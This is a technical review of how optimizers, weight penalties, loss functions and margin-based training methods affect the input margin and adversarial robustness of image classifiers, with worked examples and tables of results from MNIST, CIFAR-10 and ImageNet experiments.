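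| Algorithm | Direction of w | Largest-value | Euclidean | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinate descent | (1, 0, …, 0) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Gradient descent | (2, 1, …, 1) | 1.02 | 10.2 | 52 |
| Sign descent | (1, 1, …, 1) | 1.01 | 10.1 | 102 |

Papers often say that sign descent maximizes the "ℓ∞ margin", which can mislead because ℓ∞, the largest absolute value, is the norm of the weights here. For a linear classifier, maximizing this margin protects against perturbations measured in the dual norm, the sum of absolute values. Sign descent does worst of the three against small changes to every coordinate. To avoid this confusion, Tsilivis and colleagues name the margins after the dual norm.

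### Adam and Muon

Adam and Muon are widely used to train large language models. Adam keeps running averages of each weight's gradient and squared gradient, and divides the first by the square root of the second. If the gradient changes slowly, the result is close to 1 or −1 for every weight, as in sign descent. Muon works on whole weight matrices. It keeps a running average of each matrix's gradient and sets all the singular values of that average to 1. Singular values are the factors by which a matrix stretches inputs in different directions.

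*The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that Adam and Muon both approach stationary points of a smallest-norm problem. The norm is the largest absolute weight for Adam and the largest spectral norm among the weight matrices for Muon. A matrix's spectral norm is the most it can stretch an input. The theorems assume smooth activations, a direction that converges with a positive margin, and a learning rate that falls faster than t^(1/L − 1), which is t^(−1/2) for two layers.

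In experiments on 2,048 MNIST digits, normalized gradient descent, Adam and Muon each did well on the ratio that the theory predicts for it, and Muon had the largest spectral ratio. This ratio is directly linked to robustness because, in a fully connected ReLU network without bias terms, the product of the spectral norms is an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, which makes the ratio a lower bound on the Euclidean input margin. Whether Muon's larger spectral ratio makes networks more robust in practice is an open question.

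The condition on the learning rate turns out to matter for Adam. Gronich and Vardi (2026), in *Watch Your Step*, study learning rates proportional to t^α. For three layers, their results are as follows:

- If α is below about −0.67, Adam approaches stationary points for the largest absolute weight, as before.
- If α is between about −0.67 and −0.17, it does the same, provided that every weight keeps a nonzero share of the gradient in the limit.
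- If α is above about −0.17, which includes a constant learning rate, no fixed norm describes the outcome.

The proof of the last result covers linear networks, where different starting weights can lead to different limiting directions on the same data. This happens because of Adam's running average of squared gradients. At a constant learning rate, and with the usual setting that keeps 99.9% of this average at each step, the loss falls by a factor of e about every 2,000 steps. The gradients shrink so fast that the average soon consists mainly of old, larger values. The relative step sizes of the weights then stop changing, in a pattern set by early training. After that, Adam behaves like gradient descent with a separate fixed step size for each weight, and it approaches stationary points for a weighted Euclidean norm that depends on the run.

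Gronich and Vardi's experiments with three-layer ReLU networks on 1,024 MNIST images fit this account. The smallest score margin relative to the largest absolute weight was highest for α = −0.7 and low for both α = −0.1 and a constant rate.

Their theory leaves out a small constant, typically 10⁻⁸, that Adam adds to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Once the gradients are much smaller than this constant, Adam turns into ordinary gradient descent with momentum. In the linear run from (0, 10), Adam without the constant and with a learning rate of 0.001 would reach an input margin of 0.99 in roughly 170,000 steps, compared with 3 × 10³⁰ units of time for gradient descent. With the constant, the fast growth ends at a margin of about 0.89, after which the first weight again grows only logarithmically.

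## Experiments on weight penalties, boundary tilt and the choice of loss

In theory, hinge training can produce a boundary close to the data, particularly if nothing penalizes large weights. Between 2016 and 2023, several groups tested whether weak penalties have this effect in practice. Their networks were small by current standards, and stronger attacks have since replaced many of those they used. The tests on linear classifiers are the least dated, because the distance to a flat boundary has an exact formula and measuring it requires no attack.

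### The tilting angle

Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, argue that adversarial examples exist when the decision boundary runs close to the region that the data occupy. For linear classifiers, they measure this with the tilting angle θ, which is the angle between a classifier's weight vector and that of the nearest-centroid classifier. The nearest-centroid classifier averages the training images of each class and assigns a new image to the class with the closer average. Its weight vector points in the direction j − i, where i and j are the two class averages.

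If the two classes have equally many training points, θ determines their average distance d from the boundary. The signed distance of x from the boundary is (w·x + b)/‖w‖. Multiplying it by the label and averaging over both classes cancels the constant b, which leaves

d = ½ (w/‖w‖)·(j − i) = ½‖j − i‖ cos θ.

Tanay and Griffin (2018) derive this formula in *A New Angle on L2 Regularization*, counting the distances of misclassified points as negative. For the earlier points (1, 0) and (−1, 0) with weights (1, 10), ‖j − i‖ is 2 and θ is about 84 degrees, so d is about 0.1. The nearest-centroid classifier has θ = 0, which gives the largest possible d, 1 for these points.

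Since b cancels, d stays the same even if b puts the boundary too close to one class. With points at −1 and +1, d is 1 whether the boundary is at 0 or at 0.99.

Tilting the boundary can barely change the error rate. Suppose the data follow a normal distribution whose spread in one direction is a thousandth of its spread in another. Tanay and Griffin calculate that tilting the weight vector towards the narrow direction, from 9 to 81 degrees, changes only 0.2% of the predictions. If the data don't vary in that direction at all, tilting changes none of them, as in the example with weights (1, m).

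### How the weight norm rescales the hinge loss

A linear score is the signed distance multiplied by ‖w‖. If d(x) now stands for the signed distance of a single point x, its hinge loss is

max(0, 1 − ‖w‖·y·d(x)).

The norm therefore sets the distance at which the loss reaches zero, which is 1/‖w‖. With ‖w‖ = 100, a correctly classified point has a positive loss only if it lies within 0.01 of the boundary. Training then mostly reduces errors and does little to move the boundary away from the other points. With ‖w‖ = 0.1, every point within 10 of the boundary has a positive loss. If all the points are that close, the average loss is 1 − 0.1·d, where d is again the average distance, so reducing the loss means increasing d.

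A weight penalty controls ‖w‖ and so moves training between these two extremes. Tanay and Griffin show that the logistic loss behaves like the hinge loss at both. On separable data, however, their approximation of the loss for large norms is zero for every separating boundary, so the boundary that training reaches depends on the details covered in the last two sections.

### Support vector machines on images

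Tanay and Griffin's 2016 experiments begin with an artificial problem with an obvious solution. Each image has 100 × 100 pixels. The left half is random noise, and the right half is black in one class and white in the other. A linear support vector machine trained on 5,000 images per class used all of the right half and none of the left. Moving an image to the machine's decision boundary turned the right half gray, so a person would also place the result between the classes.

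They then replaced 5% of the images with pure noise but kept the labels. No rule can predict those labels better than chance, so the lowest possible error rate is 2.5%. With a suitable penalty, the support vector machine misclassified 2.2% of its training images and tilted by about 3 degrees. The hard-margin version fitted every training image and tilted by about 87 degrees. For pixel values between 0 and 1, the formula for d gives an average distance of about 33.5 for the penalized version and 1.6 for the hard-margin one. The adversarial changes that fooled the hard-margin version were barely visible and looked like noise, much like those that fool deep networks.

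This is a difficulty for E and Wojtowytsch's proposal because it selects exactly this hard-margin classifier, whose boundary lies very close to a typical image. A stronger weight penalty keeps the boundary farther from typical images by leaving some noise images misclassified, so the loss stays above zero.

On real digits, 3 against 7 from MNIST, Tanay and Griffin trained support vector machines at seven penalty levels. The distances below follow from their angles:

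| Training | Tilting angle | Average distance, as a share of the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest penalty | 4° | 99.7% |
| Weakest penalty | 83° | 13% |
| Tuned penalty, each pixel rescaled first | 86° | 8% |

Test error was lowest at an intermediate weight penalty. At the three weakest penalties, training error approached zero while test error rose, and the weight vectors had tilted into directions in which the images vary little. As the theory predicts, they never tilted into directions in which the images don't vary at all.

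The last row of the table comes from a classifier with a test error of only 1.2%. Before training, Tanay and Griffin had rescaled each pixel to a standard spread. If a pixel's brightness varies by only 0.001, this multiplies it by 1,000, so a weight of 1 on the rescaled pixel is equivalent to a weight of 1,000 on the original. The penalty applies to the smaller weight, even though the attacker changes the original pixel. With whitening, which rescales every direction of variation in this way, the test error was 1.5% and adversarial changes had a length of around 10⁻¹⁸. Some of the variation that whitening rescaled was just rounding error. A weight penalty therefore protects the input margin only if it applies to the weights on the inputs that the attacker changes.

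In 2018, Tanay and Griffin extended the test to every pair of digits, with 3,000 training images per class and 81 penalty levels from 0.1 to 10 million. Weak penalties gave the lowest training error, strong ones gave the largest average distance, and intermediate ones gave the lowest test error. The boundary tilted more when the digits were harder to separate, so it tilted more for 7 against 9 than for 0 against 1. With very strong penalties, the weight vector pointed in the nearest-centroid direction, but the constant b was badly off, and error rates were very high for some pairs, such as 1 against 8.

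These experiments are good evidence about the mechanism because only the penalty changed. The penalized problem has only one optimal weight vector, so the starting weights, the optimizer and the stopping time cannot explain the differences.

Tanay and Griffin also qualify the argument that having many inputs makes a linear classifier fragile. They enlarged the digits from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels and retrained the classifier. Fooling it on 99% of the test images took changes of Euclidean length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones, or about 0.16 per pixel in both cases. The extra pixels let an attacker change the score more, but they also made the original scores larger. All of these added pixels carry information about the digit. In the experiments of Donhauser and colleagues, nearly all of the 8,000 coordinates were unrelated to the label, and the extra coordinates substantially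 harmed the classifier.

### A logistic regression that Goodfellow and colleagues had broken

*Adversarial Training Versus Weight Decay* (Galloway, Tanay and Taylor, 2018) revisits an example from the 2014 paper by Goodfellow and colleagues. A logistic regression for telling 3s from 7s had a test error of 1.6%, which rose to 99% when an attacker could change every pixel by a quarter of its range. The attack moves each pixel by the full amount in whichever direction lowers the correct digit's score. This is the exact worst case for a linear classifier, so no other attack within the same limit could raise the error further.

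With a Euclidean penalty and starting weights equal to the average 3 minus the average 7, the error under attack fell to 59%, while the ordinary error rose to 4%. Most of the gain came from the direction of the weights. Before any training, the starting weights gave an error under attack of about 60% and an ordinary error of about 5.2%. These weights point in the nearest-centroid direction, and Galloway and colleagues report that training from scratch with a penalty leads to roughly the same weights.

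Galloway and colleagues also compared penalties based on different norms. When they trained from random weights with a strong penalty, both versions had an ordinary error of about 4%. The error under attack was 64% with the Euclidean penalty and 43% with a penalty on the sum of absolute weights, which is the order that the theory of dual norms predicts. An even stronger sum penalty reduced the error under attack to 25%. They still preferred the Euclidean penalty because they doubted that a model tuned to one kind of attack would withstand others.

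Their paper also gives a neat way to compare weight penalties with adversarial training. For a linear score, the adversarial hinge loss from the earlier section can be written as

max(0, 1 − ‖w‖(y·d(x) − ε)).

Adversarial training shifts every point towards the boundary by the same distance ε, however far away the point is. A weight penalty instead changes the factor ‖w‖, which stretches the loss.

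### The smallest margin and the average margin

The hard-margin classifier in Tanay and Griffin's artificial problem had a large minimum margin but a small average margin. Wu and Yu (2019), in *Understanding Adversarial Robustness*, found the same conflict between the two margins during ordinary training. They trained a logistic regression with gradient descent to distinguish 0s from 1s in MNIST, which are separable. The minimum margin rose towards that of the hard-margin support vector machine, as expected from Soudry and colleagues' theorem. The average margin dropped sharply within the first few passes through the data and kept falling even after the training error had reached zero. The changes needed to fool the classifier became harder and harder to see.

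The test error never rose, so testing on unaltered images would not have revealed the vulnerability. Wu and Yu conclude that overfitting cannot be the cause. That is true if overfitting is measured by test error, but Tanay and Griffin use the word more broadly, for a boundary that bends to fit a few unusual training points.

The average margin can fall during training while the smallest margin rises. Suppose that 99 training points lie at (10, 0) and one lies at (0, 1), all with label +1, and that the score is w·x without a constant. Training starts from zero weights, where the loss has the same slope for every point, so the first step is in the direction of the points' average. This direction is almost exactly (1, 0) and gives the largest possible average margin, about 9.9, but the single point is only 0.001 from the boundary. Once the 99 points have high scores, they contribute little to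 the gradient, and the single point's contribution turns the weights towards (0, 1). In the limit, the direction is about (0.1, 0.995) and all 100 points lie 0.995 from the boundary, so the average margin is a tenth of what it was after the first step.

The hinge loss leads to the same place. With small steps it stops at w = (0.1, 1), which is also the smallest-norm minimizer. Adding a penalty of (λ/2)‖w‖² to the average hinge loss gives these solutions:

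| λ | w | Margin of the 99 points | Margin of the single point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 or less | (0.1, 1) | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.1 | (0.1, 0.1) | 7.07 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.1, 0.01) | 9.95 | 0.10 |

The best choice of classifier depends on how large a change the attacker can make. Against changes of length 0.5, the first two classifiers get no points wrong and the third gets one wrong. Against changes of length 2, the first gets all 100 points wrong and the other two get one wrong each. No single number, such as the smallest or average margin, describes robustness to changes of every size.

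"Maximize the margin" is therefore incomplete advice. Maximizing the smallest margin gives the best guarantee that covers every training point. But if a few points are mislabeled or unusual, that guarantee can be nearly worthless, and the typical point ends up closer to the boundary. Accepting a small loss on those few points, as in the second row, can move the typical point much farther from the boundary while giving up little of value in the guarantee. Wu and Yu note that the two margins do not conflict on highly symmetric data.

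### Does the same thing happen in networks?

Wu and Yu repeated the measurement on a ten-class linear classifier, a network with one hidden layer and a convolutional network, each trained on MNIST and on CIFAR-10. In general, the smallest margin rose and the average margin fell during training. The exception was the convolutional network on MNIST, whose average margin varied between 0.94 and 1.08 without falling steadily.

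Distances to the decision boundary are exact for the linear models but estimated for the networks. Wu and Yu divided the gap between the two highest scores by the steepest slope of that gap found among 51,200 points sampled within a distance of 5 of the image. Most of these points were much farther from the image than the boundary, which they estimated was usually about 1 away or less. The estimated distance can therefore fall because the gap became steeper somewhere beyond the boundary, even if the boundary did not move.

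As a check, Wu and Yu attacked their networks with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the input to raise the loss and brings it back within the permitted distance whenever it goes beyond it. They used 1,000 steps and Euclidean distance. They also trained versions with a penalty that keeps the factor by which each layer stretches its inputs close to 1, which limits the Lipschitz constant. The table gives accuracy on MNIST in percent.

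| Network | Penalty | Unaltered | Changes up to 0.5 | Up to 1 | Up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | no | 98.2 | 89.3 | 49.2 | 5.1 |
| One hidden layer | yes | 96.0 | 91.1 | 80.6 | 34.1 |
| Convolutional | no | 99.1 | 96.0 | 90.5 | 87.5 |
| Convolutional | yes | 99.3 | 97.2 | 87.8 | 27.0 |

For the network with one hidden layer, the penalty lowered ordinary accuracy by about two points but raised accuracy under changes of length 1 by 31 points. Adding a term that directly rewards a wide average margin, which Wu and Yu proposed, raised accuracy under these changes only from 80.6% to 81.0%. On CIFAR-10, the penalty raised accuracy under changes of length 0.4 from 10% to 33% for the same kind of network.

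The convolutional rows look suspicious. Without the penalty, accuracy hardly fell as the permitted change doubled from 1 to 2. If 87.5% of the images lay at least 2 from the boundary, the average distance would be at least 1.75, but Wu and Yu's estimate is 1.01. Either the estimate is far too low or the attack missed adversarial examples within the permitted change. If the attack missed them, the penalty's apparent harm in the last column may only mean that the attack worked better on the penalized network.

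### Weight decay

Weight decay gave mixed results on deeper networks in these years. Tanay and Griffin trained LeNet, a small convolutional network, on MNIST with weight decay of 0.0001 and of 0.1, with all other settings the same. The stronger decay lowered the test error from 1.6% to 1.2%. To compare robustness, they rescaled both networks' scores so that the median confidence was 95%, then changed one image of each digit until each network assigned it a chosen wrong label with 95% confidence. The network with more weight decay needed larger changes, and these looked more meaningful to people.

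This experiment used only ten images, and its loss was cross-entropy rather than the hinge. Goodfellow and colleagues had earlier found no such benefit from penalizing the absolute values of the weights in a different network. A coefficient of 0.0025 left the network with more than 5% training error, and smaller coefficients did not improve test performance. Tanay and Griffin add that weight decay seemed to help less as models became more nonlinear.

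One reason to expect this is that the loss in a two-layer ReLU network is rescaled by the steepness of the score near each image, which differs from image to image. Weight decay limits this steepness only indirectly, through the size of all the weights. Another is that many networks use batch normalization, which rescales the outputs within a layer to a standard spread, so shrinking the layer's weights has little effect on the normalized outputs. *Batch Normalization is a Cause of Adversarial Vulnerability* (2019) finds that weight decay still helps such networks, and notes that the last layer usually has no batch normalization, so decay can still rescale the loss there, though to a lesser degree.

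Galloway and colleagues made a stronger claim for weight decay in 2018. They reported that a small CIFAR-10 network tuned with weight decay withstood medium and large changes to a limited number of pixels better than a well-known adversarially trained network, and was competitive with it when every pixel could change slightly. But the small network had about a hundredth as many parameters, so the two networks differed in architecture as well as training method.

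Melamed and colleagues trained two-layer networks on 7 points along a line in the plane and on 25 points in a plane in three-dimensional space. After ordinary training, the boundary passed close to the points in the direction perpendicular to the data. Adding a weight penalty or using smaller starting weights made the boundary cross the data nearly at a right angle, which is the network equivalent of removing the tilt. They also trained a three-layer network, changing only the size of the first layer's starting weights. Shrinking these weights improved robustness to perpendicular changes and to unrestricted changes, while robustness to changes within the data's own directions stayed almost the same. Large starting weights that training left in place were therefore a cause of the fragility in the directions the data doesn't use, as the theory predicts.

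*Bag of Tricks for Adversarial Training* (2020) tests weight decay in a much larger network, combined with adversarial training. Weight decay of 0.0005 gave better robustness than 0.0001 or 0.0002. Networks with weaker decay fit the training data sooner and then overfit, so comparing all the networks after the same number of passes could have confused the effect of decay with the effect of when training stopped. The runs with weaker decay therefore had their learning rate lowered earlier, just before they began to overfit. All the networks then reached the same accuracy on unaltered images, but those with weaker decay were still less robust. This suggests that accuracy on unaltered images is a poor guide for choosing the amount of weight decay.

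### Data far from the origin

Nar, Ocal and colleagues (2019), in *Cross-Entropy Loss and Low-Rank Features Have Responsibility for Adversarial Examples*, attribute adversarial examples more to the loss than to the missing weight penalty. They build on the earlier point that gradient descent approaches the solution with the smallest ‖w‖² + b². This can matter a great deal when the data lie far from the origin and vary in only a few directions.

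The best boundary between the points (21, 1), labelled +1, and (19, 1), labelled −1, is the vertical line through 20, at a distance of 1 from both. It requires w = (1, 0) and b = −20, so ‖w‖² + b² = 401. The weights (1, −10) with b = −10 produce the same two scores, 1 and −1, but reduce ‖w‖² + b² to 201. Training approaches this second solution, whose input margin is only 0.1. The second coordinate is the same for both points, so its weight acts like a second bias, and training splits the required shift of −20 between that weight and b.

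Nar and colleagues prove a general bound. Let γ be the best possible margin and D the length of the part that all training points have in common in the directions where they don't vary. Scale w and b so that the scores of the closest pair from opposite classes differ by 2, and let B be the resulting constant. The margin is then at most

1 / √(1/γ² + B²D²).

In the example γ = 1, D = 1 and B = −10, which gives 1/√101, or about 0.1.

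Centering the data removes the problem here too. Inputs are easy to center, but a network's last layer works on features computed by the earlier layers, and these features are not centered by default. In a four-layer network that Nar and colleagues trained to tell planes from horses in CIFAR-10, the 84 features of the last hidden layer varied in only two directions after training with momentum. With the Adam optimizer or with batch normalization, 20 directions accounted for almost all of the variation. So the last layer may have a poor margin in feature space. Whether the margin in input space is also poor depends on how sharply the earlier layers' outputs change with the input.

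The hinge loss would not have helped in the two-point example. If training starts from zero, every update changes the second weight and b by the same amount, so the two stay equal, and no boundary of that form has a margin above about 0.1. Nar and colleagues write that poor margins are not unique to cross-entropy and that other well-known losses will probably fail too.

Their alternative, differential training, applies the loss to pairs of points from opposite classes. For a linear classifier, it sums log(1 + e^(−w·(x − x′))) over all pairs, where x has label +1 and x′ has label −1. Whatever the points have in common cancels in x − x′. In the example, the only difference is (2, 0), so w points along (1, 0). Nar and colleagues prove that gradient descent on this sum leads to the maximum-margin direction. The method then sets the constant b so that the boundary lies halfway between the classes.

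For networks, this version did not produce wide input margins in their experiments, so they replaced it with the squared loss (h(x) − h(x′) − 1)², which is zero when the score difference between the classes is exactly 1. On planes against horses, differential training and cross-entropy both fitted all the training images, and their test accuracies were 94.65% and 93.65%. Differential training kept much higher accuracy under projected gradient descent and an attack by Carlini and Wagner, and projected gradient descent failed against it on most test images.

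The experiment that produced this large difference changed two things at once, replacing single points with pairs and cross-entropy with a squared loss. The logistic version failed, which suggests that much of the difference came from the squared loss. Nar and colleagues offer a similar explanation, since they expect squared losses to favor networks with small Lipschitz constants. Both attacks were also general-purpose, and later work showed that such attacks can easily overstate the robustness of a network trained with an unusual loss.

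### Hinge loss against cross-entropy under strong attacks

The most direct test of E and Wojtowytsch's worry would be to train identical deep networks with the hinge loss and with cross-entropy, then attack both as strongly as possible. Very few good tests of this kind exist, even in the literature of 2025 and 2026. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) lists both losses as common substitutes for the error rate, which changes in jumps as the weights change and so provides no useful gradient for training. Zhong designs smooth losses for adversarial training and proves consistency bounds for them, but these losses belong to the cross-entropy family.

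*Learning the Robustness Mechanism with Bilevel Optimization* (2026) compares the two losses mathematically. With more than two classes, the hinge loss becomes

max(0, 1 + highest wrong score − right score).

If an attacker can change the input to a linear last layer by up to ε, the score of a wrong class k can rise relative to that of the right class y by at most ε‖w_k − w_y‖, where the norm is dual to the one that limits the attacker. Adding this amount to each wrong class's score before taking the highest gives the worst-case hinge loss. Worst-case cross-entropy has no equally simple formula, because cross-entropy sums contributions from all the wrong classes and a single perturbation usually cannot maximize them all at once.

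This difference also affects attacks. Suppose an attacker can choose between two perturbations of an image with three possible labels. With the first, the network gives the right label a probability of 40% and the others 30% each. With the second, it gives the right label 45% and one wrong label 55%. Cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the right label, so it is higher for the first perturbation, at 0.92 against 0.80. But only the second makes the network misclassify the image. An attack that maximizes cross-entropy could therefore miss an adversarial example that an attack on the multi-class hinge loss would find.

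The size of the scores is a more serious problem. *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020) explains that the gradient of cross-entropy can become so small that a computer rounds it to zero. If the right score exceeds all others by 200, for instance, the gradient contains a factor of about e^(−200), and an attack that follows it does not move. Multiplying all scores by a constant can thus make a network appear robust without moving its boundary. The paper introduces AutoAttack, which combines several attacks, including one whose loss does not change when the scores are rescaled.

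Hinge training stops raising a score margin once it reaches 1, whereas cross-entropy training keeps raising it, and weight decay limits it. Comparing losses with an attack that depends on the size of the scores could therefore make the cross-entropy network look more robust than it is and hide the benefit of a weight penalty.

The closest good comparison is between cross-entropy and the squared loss, not the hinge loss. In *Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2021) trained standard image networks five times with each loss and averaged the results. They had proved that very wide two-layer networks trained with the squared loss keep their boundary at least a fixed distance from well-separated data, although the theorem does not give a value for that distance. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 in percent, with each pixel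 value changing by at most 2/255 or 8/255 of its range.

| Network | Loss | Unaltered | Gradient attack, 2/255 | AutoAttack, 2/255 | Gradient attack, 8/255 | AutoAttack, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | cross-entropy | 95.2 | 8.8 | 2.7 | 0 | 0 |
| ResNet-18 | squared | 95.0 | 30.5 | 4.1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | cross-entropy | 93.9 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0 | 0 |
| Wide ResNet | squared | 95.0 | 37.5 | 5.4 | 7.9 | 0 |

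Training with the squared loss made a real but small difference to robustness. Its lead is large under 100 steps of projected gradient descent, but most of it disappears under AutoAttack, a stronger attack. For the wide network at 2/255, the lead shrinks from 36 percentage points to 5, and at 8/255 neither loss leaves any robustness under AutoAttack. On CIFAR-100, the squared loss led by 2 to 3 points under AutoAttack at 2/255.

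The loss seems to matter more when combined with adversarial training. With changes of up to 8/255 and seven attack steps per training update, Hu and colleagues' ResNet-18 reached 41.9% accuracy under AutoAttack with cross-entropy and 44.8% with the squared loss. Ordinary accuracy was 84.5% with both losses. With three attack steps, accuracy under AutoAttack was 37.1% with cross-entropy and 40.5% with the squared loss. The squared-loss networks were also trained against a different attack, designed for their scores, so the loss alone may not explain the gain of about 3 points. *Revisiting and Advancing Adversarial Training Through A Simple Baseline* (2023) also reports better robustness under AutoAttack with a squared loss, and a smaller drop in robustness from the best point in training to the end.

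These results do not carry over to the hinge loss, which does not penalize scores that overshoot their targets.

A test with the hinge loss itself would also have to separate the effect of the loss from the effects of the other training settings. A learning rate that suits one loss may not suit the other. After the same number of passes through the data, the hinge-trained network may have stopped changing while the other is still changing. The same weight decay coefficient can also be stronger relative to one loss than to the other. Hu and colleagues chose the better of two combinations of learning rate and batch size for each network and left the other settings at their defaults, which are usually chosen for cross-entropy. Tuning all the settings separately for each loss would be fairer, but a difference in robustness could then come from any setting that differed, not only from the loss.

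## Training methods that target the input margin, and how they score

Weight decay and the choice between standard losses affect the input margin only indirectly. Other methods put the distance to the boundary into the training objective. Some estimate this distance for each training point and apply a hinge to the estimate. Others fix the network's Lipschitz constant in advance, so that every score is a proven distance. Adversarial training gives the best results under attack. In this section, m is the target distance.

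### A hinge on an estimated distance

The exact distance from a point to a network's decision boundary is too hard to compute during training. Elsayed, Krishnan and colleagues (2018), in *Large Margin Deep Networks for Classification*, estimate it by treating the score as linear around the point. Let ∇h(x) be the gradient of the score, which lists how fast the score changes with each input coordinate. The estimated distance is

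|h(x)| / ‖∇h(x)‖,

where the norm is dual to the one that measures perturbations. For a linear score the gradient is w, and the estimate is exact. With two classes, their loss is

max(0, m − y·h(x) / ‖∇h(x)‖).

With more classes, they apply the same formula to the difference between the right score and each wrong one.

Multiplying h by 10 also multiplies its gradient by 10, so rescaling the score no longer lowers the loss. For the earlier training points, −1 and +1, with the score k(x − t), the distances from the boundary are 1 + t and 1 − t for any k. With m = 1, the two losses add up to |t|, which is zero only for the best boundary, t = 0. With m = 0.5, both losses are zero for every t between −0.5 and 0.5. With m = 2, the losses are 1 − t and 1 + t when the boundary lies between the points. They always add up to 2, so minimizing the loss doesn't favor t = 0 over any other boundary in that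 range.

The denominator adds a lot of computation to training because its gradient involves second derivatives. Elsayed and colleagues therefore treat it as a constant within each update and recompute it for the next. On MNIST, this shortcut hardly changed the accuracy. For a linear classifier, each update then has the same direction as under the ordinary hinge loss, and only the stopping point changes. From the earlier start at (0, 10), ordinary hinge training stops at (1, 10) with an input margin of 0.1. Training with a target input margin of m = 0.9 would continue until the first weight reached about 20.6.

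The estimate can be badly wrong where the score is nonlinear. In the earlier example with a narrow spike at 0.999, the score and its gradient at the training point +1 are both 1, so the estimated distance is 1, but the boundary is about 0.001 away.

Elsayed and colleagues report almost no drop in clean accuracy, the accuracy on unaltered images. On MNIST, their networks and one trained with cross-entropy both reached 99.4%, and one trained mainly with the ordinary hinge loss reached 99.2%. On ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes, networks trained with the new loss and with cross-entropy both reached about 78%. Training with the new loss took 20% to 60% longer.

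The new loss raised accuracy on ImageNet from 33% to 44% under attacks that changed each pixel value by up to 0.1. Accuracy under attack also rose from 67% to 90% on MNIST and by about 14 points on CIFAR-10. None of these attacks was strong. The ImageNet attack took a single gradient step, and the MNIST and CIFAR-10 images came from attacks on a different network. The best networks also applied the hinge to distances in their hidden layers, so the gains did not come from the input margin alone. Later work on margins found that methods based on such local estimates had not achieved strong robustness.

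### A perturbation size for every point

That later work, *MMA ("max-margin adversarial") Training* (Ding, Sharma and colleagues, 2018), searches for the boundary instead of extrapolating to it. A correctly classified point at distance d from the boundary has loss max(0, m − d), and a misclassified point gets an ordinary classification loss.

The input margin d is the distance from x to the nearest boundary point, x + r. Finding that point takes a search, so it isn't obvious how to change the weights to increase d. The score at x + r is zero, so an update that raises the score margin there puts that point on the correct side, and an attacker has to go farther. Ding and colleagues prove that, under smoothness conditions, the gradient of d with respect to the weights is proportional to the gradient of the score margin at x + r. A small step that lowers the loss at x + r is therefore enough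 to increase d.

For each batch of images, training works as follows:

1. Attack every correctly classified image by projected gradient descent, using the perturbation size stored for that image.
2. Search along the direction of the resulting perturbation for the length at which the prediction flips. Store this length as the new estimate of d.
3. Leave out the boundary points of images whose d is already m or more.
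4. Update the weights to lower the cross-entropy at the remaining boundary points and, with half as much weight, on the original images.

The last step uses cross-entropy instead of the plain score difference because the score difference gave unstable gradients. In practice, then, the method keeps only the flat part of the hinge, as the rule that drops distant points. Training includes the original images because, without them, the loss became so flat around each image that the attack was bad at finding the boundary.

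Ordinary adversarial training uses one perturbation size ε for all images. According to Ding and colleagues, if ε is smaller than a point's current margin, this training raises a lower bound on the margin. If ε is larger, training lowers the loss at a point beyond the boundary, which may not increase the margin. They checked this on 500 CIFAR-10 training images with Euclidean perturbations. After training with ε fixed at 2.5, 37.8% of the images were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after MMA training with m = 3.

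Ding and colleagues also compared accuracy on CIFAR-10 test images when every pixel value may change by a given amount. The table gives percentages. TRADES is a variant of adversarial training that penalizes differences between the predictions for an image and for its perturbed copy.

| Training | Unaltered | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed size 8/255 | 85.1 | 67.7 | 46.5 | 12.3 |
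| Fixed size 16/255 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 46.1 | 22.7 |
| MMA, m = 12/255 | 88.6 | 68.0 | 43.4 | 11.5 |
| MMA, m = 32/255 | 84.4 | 64.8 | 47.2 | 18.9 |
| TRADES | 84.9 | 71.0 | 52.9 | 18.2 |

MMA's main advantage is that m needs little tuning. Training with a fixed perturbation size of 24/255 left the network at 10.9% accuracy on unaltered images, close to guessing, whereas MMA still worked with m = 32/255. Raising the fixed size gradually from zero also avoided the collapse. Compared with training at a fixed size of 8/255, MMA with m = 32/255 was less than a point more accurate against perturbations of 8/255 and almost 7 points more accurate against 16/255, but 3 points less accurate against 4/255. TRADES doesn't set a perturbation size for each image, and it was nearly 6 points better than MMA at 8/255. Most of the robustness in this table therefore seems to come from training on perturbed images,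 with the margin rule mainly changing how that robustness is spread over perturbation sizes.

These figures are outdated. An image counted as robust if it survived 320 attacks, but all of them used projected gradient descent, and most targeted other networks. The figures also predate AutoAttack, which later removed most of the squared loss's apparent lead over cross-entropy.

### When the score is a distance

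The trouble with the hinge loss is that a network can meet its target by becoming steeper. Suppose we build the network so that its Lipschitz constant is at most 1. A score of size m then certifies that the boundary is at least m away, by the bound given earlier. The hinge loss with target m becomes

max(0, m − y·h(x)),

and if it is zero on the training set, every training point has a proven input margin of at least m. The target is now a length in the units of the input. The same certificate works for new inputs, and computing it takes only the single pass through the network that produces the score, as Brau and colleagues point out.

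Such a network consists of layers that never increase the distance between two inputs. Its weight matrices are usually orthogonal, so they rotate or reflect their input without changing its length. Preserving length matters because a score that is much flatter than the constraint allows stays small, and a small score certifies only a small distance. ReLU neurons discard negative values, which flattens the score, so these networks use other activations, such as one that sorts the numbers in each pair.

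With several classes, the certified distance depends on the gap between the two highest scores. *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss* (Lai, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides this gap by √2 times the network's Lipschitz constant, so a gap of 0.5 in a network with constant 1 certifies a distance of about 0.35.

### Adding a transport term to the hinge

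Even here, the hinge loss ignores every point that has reached the target. *Achieving robustness in classification using optimal transport with hinge regularization* (Serrurier, Mamalet and colleagues, 2020) adds a second term, −y·h(x), averaged over each class. It rewards larger scores without limit, but the Lipschitz constraint keeps them finite. When minimized alone, this term measures the Wasserstein distance between the classes, which is the smallest average distance the inputs of one class would have to move to become those of the other.

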